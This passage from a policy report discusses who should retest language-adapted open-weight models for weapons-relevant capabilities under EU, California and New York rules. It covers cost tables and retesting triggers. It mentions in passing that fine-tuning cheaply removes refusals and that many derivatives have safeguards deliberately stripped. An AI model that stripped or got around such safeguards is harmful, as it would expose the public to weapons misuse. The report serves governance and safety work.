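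Refusals can weaken with even less training, as they did after the thousand harmless examples that Hawkins and colleagues used. A token count can't distinguish any of these cases from a harmless adaptation of the same size, because it doesn't measure what the text is about or how the model behaves afterwards.

The rule can also apply to harmless projects. An adapter that trained a model on five trillion tokens of ordinary web pages would become a provider even if the training added no knowledge about weapons.

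The European Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, because the condition is a significant change in the model and compute is only an indicator of that. But adapters probably don't need to worry about this, because the Commission tells developers in its answers to common questions that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

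*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposed another approach, comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models. An assessor could compare their abilities area by area, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers could reveal changes that an average score hides, such as an improvement in virology offset by a decline in history.

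This would be much closer to what an adapter needs to know, but it requires extensive testing of every modified model. The study's alternative, which needs less testing, was to predict the change from proxies such as the amount of compute and data, once experiments had established how well those proxies work. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not propose a threshold for either method. They also noted that fine-tuning a model to improve or remove its knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could affect whether it counts as a systemic-risk model.

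### Why the bar is so high

The Commission set a high bar mainly because it doesn't want everyone who fine-tunes a model to take on a provider's duties. In its view, this lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models.

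Compute is also easy to check, although the Commission acknowledges that it is an imperfect proxy for capability. The Commission expects few current modifications to cross the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

An April 2025 draft would have covered many more adapters. It set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifying ordinary models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A 100-billion-token adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B would have passed that threshold. The Estonian 8B model would have fallen slightly short, and its 70B successor would have exceeded it about eightfold. The final threshold for Llama 3.1 8B is 80 times higher than the draft one.

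The draft also covered modifications that take a model's total compute past 10^25 FLOP. If a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an adapter added 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the adapter would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model under the draft. The final section on modifiers does not include this condition, and the added compute is only 22% of the original.

Raising the threshold was sensible for small language projects. The draft would have given them duties mostly about documentation and copyright, and complying with those wouldn't have shown whether a derivative was dangerous.

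### What an adapter above the bar has to do

A provider's duties depend on whether the model carries systemic risk and, for ordinary models, on its licence.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with a free and open-source licence | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the EU's AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
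| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

For an ordinary model, the modifier's obligations cover only its own changes and the data it added. An adapter who trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6 trillion tokens and released it under an open licence would therefore need a copyright policy and a summary of the new data, but would not have to test for hazardous capabilities. The summary could help outsiders notice, for example, a large collection of scientific papers in that data.

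The duties are much heavier if the base model already counts as a systemic-risk model, because the Commission then presumes that the derivative does too. The adapter must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and then test the model and reduce its risks. The adapter can argue that the derivative isn't among the most capable models, but the Commission won't accept safeguards, such as added refusals, as grounds for removing the classification.

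These rules apply only to models placed on the EU market. Uploading weights to a public repository in the course of a commercial activity can count as placing a model on that market, even if the company is based in Japan and the download is free. It is less clear how this applies to a university group that publishes a model for research. When several organisations build a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider.

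### Whether the rule is binding, and whether it has changed

The guidelines aren't legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission promises to consider each case individually. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so an adapter who ignores them takes a risk.

That risk increased on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

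The one-third rule appears to be unchanged as of early December 2026. In May, the publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 version. EU governments approved a law simplifying some of the AI rules in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), but there is no sign that it changed how the rules treat modifiers. The Commission has said it may revise the guidelines itself as technology and the market change.

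Recent enforcement has concerned much larger companies. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents.

### What the base's developer has to foresee

The Commission makes some modifiers responsible for systemic risk because it believes that, above the one-third threshold, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how the modification will change that risk. This suggests that the Commission expects the original provider to account for smaller modifications, including nearly all language adaptation.

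That division of responsibility would work well if developers could predict the effects of smaller modifications, but Pacchiardi and colleagues doubted that they could. They knew of no technique for calculating, before release, how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and were sceptical that one would appear soon.

Their doubts are about a general bound on behaviour, which is more ambitious than OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss. But the same doubts apply to any developer that presents such an estimate as a guarantee.

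The AI Act's rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, resembles the coverage test. A change to such a system counts as substantial only if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and the change affects the system's compliance or purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered a similar approach for general-purpose models, in which developers would assess certain kinds of modification in advance. They concluded that this would be hard without a way to predict the results.

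The Act also requires only the providers of systemic-risk models to assess these dangers. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Llama 3.1 70B with about 6.3 × 10^24, both below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk if it is unusually capable or influential. Unless it designates them, these rules don't require Meta or an adapter to test the two Llama models for hazardous capabilities.

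Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. These small models can also stay below the threshold, because the Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute that trained the larger model. They may be much more capable than expected from their own training compute.

For bases that do carry systemic risk, the details are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. Developers who sign make several commitments that bear on modification:

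- They test the model with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it, using methods such as fine-tuning.
- They choose safeguards that withstand attack, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and take into account how they will release the model.
- They leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that missed something, and safeguards that fail.
- They record the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

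A developer who did all this for an open-weight model would come close to meeting the coverage test. The first commitment should produce M, and the margin would keep M some distance below the threshold. But like Meta's framework, the code focuses mainly on deliberate misuse, and it doesn't specify a test in which the developer adds a large, general corpus, as a language project would.

The conditions recorded in the last commitment could be especially useful to adapters. For example, a developer might write that its conclusion no longer holds if someone trains the model on a large amount of virology. However, the full report goes to the AI Office, and the developer has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so an adapter may never see the warning.

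After release, signatories continue to monitor the model and give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also tell those who modify the model how to report serious incidents. Signatories must update the original assessment if new evidence seriously undermines it, such as a derivative that is more dangerous than expected.

The code also contains a shortcut that resembles the coverage test. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed if the new model creates no materially different threats and scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The new model must also have no other known difference, including in its safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. An adapter above the one-third threshold might try to use this shortcut by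 comparing its derivative with the base model.

A derivative that has lost refusals would probably fail the last condition, although it could still pass the coverage test. The adapter would also need nearly all the information required to fully assess the base model, and downloading the weights provides only part of it.

Meta declined to sign the code, as The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. It must still meet the Act's requirements if a model carries systemic risk, and the Commission expects it to explain how its own measures meet them. Someone adapting a Meta model therefore can't assume that Meta followed the code's methods.

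Meta may owe adapters some information regardless of the model's risk. For ordinary models, only a free and open-source licence removes the duty to provide documentation. A licence does not qualify if it sets limits based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence. Muse Spark Open's licence probably would not qualify either, because it requires high-revenue companies to make a separate agreement. The documentation would cover the model's general capabilities, limitations and training data, but not necessarily its hazardous capability after fine-tuning.

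### California adds the compute together

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). California therefore adds the compute used for modifications to the compute used for the original run, whereas the Commission compares the two.

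For small models this makes little difference. An adapter of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 2,000 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

Adding the base model's compute to the adapter's matters more when the base is very large. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and an adapter added 10^23. The derivative's total is above the threshold, but the duties of a frontier developer would probably stay with the original developer rather than pass to the adapter. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it has used or intends to use itself, and this adapter contributed less than 0.1% of the total.

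The duties under SB 53 include publishing a safety framework, reporting on a new frontier model before releasing it, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and reporting critical incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Some of these duties apply only to large frontier developers, which PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

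According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that the model could give expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. A developer that publishes weights would struggle to argue that fine-tuning is unforeseeable. But that reasoning only helps adapters whose base model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most language projects use much smaller models.

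California's lawmakers recognised this limit in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

A separate California law could apply to adapters sooner. As summarised in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, it requires developers to publish documentation about training data when they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The summary mentions no compute threshold. Like the EU's training-data summary, this documentation could reveal a worrying corpus, but publishing it doesn't require anyone to test the resulting model.

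### New York's attention to distilled models

New York's RAISE Act began with a similar threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This would have included some small models whose own training compute fell below the threshold, though few language projects spend that much. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

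The bill was also narrower than SB 53 because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it covered harm only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That would make it harder to hold the base model's developer responsible for a derivative, since the derivative could have become dangerous mainly because of training data someone else chose.

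## Proposals for who should reassess an adapted model

Under current EU and US law, almost no developer who adapts a model to a new language has to test it for hazardous capabilities. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, no mechanism exists for evaluating derivative models before people use them.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose making models more open only as evidence of their safety grows. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would lead on setting risk thresholds and documenting test methods. Developers would assess each model against the best available standards before release. If a frontier model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Özcan and colleagues also want more investment in safeguards that survive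 modification, such as encryption that lets only authorised users change the weights, though they describe these methods as early-stage.

These proposals mainly concern the original release. They would give an adapter a published threshold and a documented test, but someone would still have to run the test on the derivative. Other documents assign at least part of that job to the base model's developer, the adapter, a government institute or the platform that hosts the weights.

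### The base's developer

A developer that has properly assessed its base model already has the tests, the baseline scores and experts who can interpret them, so testing another model from the same family would take it far less work than it would take a newcomer. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a draft voluntary guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, focuses on developers because they know the most about a model's design and decide how to release it. NIST, the US standards agency that housed the institute, added advice for the rest of the supply chain in this second draft but kept developers as the main audience.

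However, a developer usually doesn't know who is adapting its model. Someone can train the weights and publish the result without telling the developer. The developer can then test the derivative, but by that time other people can download it too. The developer also has little incentive to look, because finding a dangerous derivative would cast doubt on its own decision to publish the weights.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research organisations that supports open AI, objected to the first draft of the guideline on other grounds. It argued that making developers micromanage what others do with a model conflicts with open-source principles, and that each organisation should handle the risks it is best placed to reduce.

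A more limited role for the developer would meet much of this objection. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) propose that developers identify in advance which modifications are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, give adapters the information they need to avoid these, and recommend tests for modified models. A working-paper version compares this with US rules on food additives, which require additive manufacturers to tell food producers how to stay within safe limits.

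A developer could state, for example, that its assessment holds for adaptation on up to 100 billion tokens of general text but not for training on a large collection of virology papers. It could do this without tracking down any derivatives. Williams and colleagues accept that developers are unlikely to predict every risky modification, so someone would still have to check the cases the instructions don't cover.

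### The adapter

The adapter has the derivative before anyone else, knows what was in the training data and can delay the release. These are strong reasons to have the adapter reassess the model, since nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that open models carry a "Safety Card" listing what has and hasn't been evaluated. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations, because safety properties don't transfer automatically to derivatives. The card has a box for stating that nobody has systematically tested safety across languages. The Estonian team, which disclosed that it had done no safety evaluation in Estonian, could have ticked it. Ticking the box would discourage users from assuming that Meta's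 results still applied, though it wouldn't make the model safer.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, would divide the work. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which reports on a workshop the nonprofit held with GitHub, assigns safety and misuse evaluations primarily to the base model's developer and gives adapters and application developers a secondary role. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also recommends spreading responsibility across these groups. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that when so many organisations share responsibility, it can end up with none of them. An adapter may assume that the developer's tests were enough, while the developer expects adapters to test their own models.

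The main objection to relying on adapters is that few can do the hardest tests. A small language project typically employs linguists and engineers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that even organisations building foundation models may lack access to the necessary expertise, because information about biological and chemical weapons is closely guarded. Williams and colleagues add that if many more organisations had to produce detailed safety arguments, there might not be enough qualified people to write or review them. Small teams might abandon their projects or ignore the rules.

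Williams and colleagues therefore suggest starting with voluntary guidance. A team that suspects its adaptation has made a model riskier would assess the model, possibly with the original developer's help, and deploy it only if it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is a modest request, and government guidance might also influence how courts judge whether a team took reasonable care. However, teams that never consider whether they have added hazardous knowledge would have no reason to do the assessment.

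An adapter might also be able to rely on the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The adapter would then only have to show that the derivative stays within the limits of that argument, which is close to the coverage test. The working paper compares this with generic drugs, whose manufacturers must show that their product is equivalent to the original. The comparison works only if someone has properly assessed the original. A regulator has approved the brand-name drug, but most popular base models have no published safety case.

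### A government institute

Government institutes can keep the details of a test secret. A realistic test of biological weapons capability may contain information that would help an attacker, so a developer can't safely publish it for adapters to use. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, use classified data to design evaluations, and turn the findings into guidance that doesn't expose the sensitive details. An institute could also offer to run secret tests on an adapter's model and return only a result such as "no meaningful increase over the base model".

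An institute would not have the capacity to test every derivative. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives on Hugging Face of just four base models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Testing one every working day would take more than ten years, and by then people would have published many more.

Institutes also have different priorities. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that the British institute was strongly committed to testing frontier models, that Singapore's was more interested in particular applications, and that the American institute's future was uncertain. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested DeepSeek and Kimi models. Those were original models, and it is unclear whether any government institute has tested a language-adapted model for hazardous capability. A language project might also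 have trouble finding an institute whose staff speak its language.

Institutes could make better use of their time by writing tests and retesting the most popular base models. A new worst-case result for Llama or Qwen would help everyone adapting that model, whereas a result for one derivative helps mainly its own users. For the few derivatives that deserve individual testing, an adapter could give an institute access before publishing the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did something similar with its own GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings before publishing the weights.

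### The hosting platform

Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope host a large share of public derivatives, including many from makers unknown to the base model's developer. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control once weights are public. A platform could refuse to list a model until its maker had filled in a safety card, or show a warning when only the base model had been evaluated.

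Srikumar and colleagues describe a possible pre-upload review in which the platform would check a model's documentation, including the guidance for users, against published criteria. *Safety Direction Adapter* suggests that part of this review is practical at scale. After keyword filtering had cut the 2,700 derivatives to about 1,300, a language model read each description and judged whether it documented the task, training method, dataset and safety. This kind of check can establish that a document mentions safety, but not whether the tests were any good.

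Automated scanning has a similar limit. Özcan and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner that works with Hugging Face, has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models. It looks for problems such as backdoors and code that could attack the user's computer. It would not flag a model for having learned too much virology, because that knowledge is not malicious code.

Srikumar and colleagues also give reasons to be wary of reviews before upload. Open projects often publish many versions, and waiting for approval each time would disrupt their work. Reviewing models could also make a platform more like a publisher than a neutral host. Platforms can't see models that partners share privately. Tse and colleagues also report that restrictions on the original model don't reliably carry over to uploaded derivatives. Platforms are well placed to require evidence from adapters, but someone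 else would need to produce it.

### What reassessment would cost

The price of a test depends mostly on how much expert work it needs. The figures below come from experiments on different models, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Task | Evidence on cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from a private copy | A few hundred dollars of computing or less | Most adapters |
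| Asking public multiple-choice questions, such as WMDP's | Probably a few dollars of computing for an 8-billion-parameter model | Most adapters |
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on risky biology papers | About $50 of computing per run, plus the work of selecting the papers | Developers and institutes |
| Creating datasets and an exam like WMDP | More than $200,000 | Institutes, large developers or a shared fund |

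The Estonian team's main training stages cost about $33,000 at the rough price used earlier. Running public questions on the model before and after adaptation would add little, but creating a new exam would have cost about six times as much as the training, so it makes sense for one organisation to pay for an exam that many adapters can use.

Public test suites such as WMDP, Cybench and SORRY-Bench already provide some of the tests needed to reassess an adapted model, but they are mainly in English. Models may also have seen the questions during training, and WMDP is too easy to show gains in strong base models.

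The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators begin with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests and move to more precise and costly ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk. Most language-adapted models would probably need only the inexpensive tests, provided that developers had thoroughly assessed the base models.

Adapters that need more testing could hire outside evaluators, but a full assessment may require several. Besides FAR.AI, Thinking Machines used Apollo Research to assess loss of control, Scale AI for general misuse and Handshake AI for the safety of vulnerable users. A university group probably could not afford this many evaluators. Thinking Machines also announced grants for safety work on its fine-tuning service, and similar grants could pay for testing adapted models.

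### When to test again

Suppose a team adapts Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to a small language using 2 billion tokens of text, 1.2 billion of which come from medical theses, journals and hospital guidelines. The team also trains the model to refuse harmful requests in the new language, and its refusal rate stays at 90%. At the Estonian team's pace, the main training would cost about $1,800.

The table applies four possible triggers to this invented project. The limits for data, refusals and time are also invented.

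| Trigger | Result | Does it require a new test? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above a set share of the base's | About 0.01% of the base's compute | No |
| More than 100 million tokens of biomedical text | 1.2 billion tokens | Yes |
| Refusal rate falls by more than 5 points | No change | No |
| A year has passed | The team released the model 12 months ago | Yes, but late |

The project uses far too little **compute** to meet the EU's one-third rule or the threshold in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which proposes counting fine-tuning towards existing thresholds once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, 15% would mean fine-tuning on more than 2 trillion tokens. The proposal is meant to catch developers who leave much of a frontier model's training to the fine-tuning stage, and is deliberately designed to avoid burdening small organisations.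 *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that removing a model's safeguards also takes too little compute to reach any significant threshold.

**Hazardous-domain data** is the only one of the four that identifies this project before release. The project uses about four times as much biomedical text as the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues used to restore part of a filtered model's knowledge, although hospital guidelines would teach far less about weapons than papers chosen for that purpose. Williams and colleagues warn in their working paper that separating text about weapons from general biology may be impossible.

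A sensible trigger for reassessment would depend on both the amount of technical text and its share of the corpus. If 0.94% of ThaiLLM's 64 billion tokens concerned risky biology, the share that O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged on English web pages, the total would be about 600 million. An ordinary national corpus would then exceed a limit of 100 million tokens simply because it was large.

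Checking for refusal loss would flag Gemma 3 1B after its training on harmless Portuguese examples, but it would miss a model that had learned dangerous biology and still refused harmful requests. A developer who finds a large drop in refusals after adapting a model should restore them. The developer needs to repeat the weapons tests only if nobody has measured what the base model can do without refusals.

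**Reassessing a model at fixed intervals** can't prevent a risky release, because people may have been downloading the model for a year before anyone tests it. It is more useful for popular base models, whose worst-case estimates become less reliable with age.

The best arrangement for the invented project would be an inexpensive test, triggered by the biomedical text. The team would compare the base and the derivative, without refusals, on hard enough questions in both languages. It could stop there if scores on hazardous biology rose no more than scores on ordinary biology. A larger rise would justify paying for expert help. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of an assessment after any material change in training data. By the same principle, this team could concentrate on biology and skip the hacking tests.

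Williams and colleagues propose a legal test that would work less well here. They would impose duties on an adapter only if the law already covered the base model and the adapter either had knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the developer, much better performance in a high-risk area, or the use of a large amount of compute.

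Llama 3.1 8B is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so if the regime covered only models above it, the hypothetical team would have no duties, regardless of what its corpus contained. If the base model were large enough to exceed the threshold, the biomedical text could count as a reason for concern. But a team that accidentally weakened refusals and never measured them would not have weakened them knowingly, so the rule could reward teams for not testing.

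### People who would ignore the duty

A duty to reassess would burden honest adapters and do little about the people most likely to cause harm. Someone who wants a model to help with a weapon won't fill in a safety card or send the model to an institute. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of versions of open models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed.

This is a good argument against presenting reassessment as a defence against deliberate misuse. But honest adapters can cause harm by accident. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish such reckless use, by people who are misguided or uninformed, from deliberate misuse. They recommend that product-safety rules address recklessness too, while misuse may call for wider measures such as better security at biological laboratories. A ministry-funded language model may reach schools, companies and public offices whose staff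 assume someone has checked it. Its makers want to keep that trust, so most would probably follow a reasonable testing rule.

Testing trusted models can also make misuse slightly harder. Tse and colleagues note that people with few resources can download a model that a more skilled team has already modified, instead of modifying one themselves. If a well-funded project accidentally added dangerous knowledge to its model, an attacker could download it for free. A test before release might prevent this.

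Many uncensored models are already available, so an adapted model that only refuses less often gives an attacker little that is new. For catastrophic risks, developers who adapt a model should therefore focus mainly on measuring new hazardous knowledge and improved performance in languages that existing models handle badly. Refusal tests are still worth running to protect ordinary users.

There is also a case for waiting before making any of this compulsory. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of concrete harm caused by modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. They recommend monitoring incidents and regulating adapters directly only if enough harm occurs despite voluntary guidance and rules for base developers. This approach is reasonable for common, limited harms but poor for biological weapons, because the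 first clear example could be a catastrophe. In the meantime, it would be proportionate to ask adapters with unusually technical corpora to run an inexpensive test before release.
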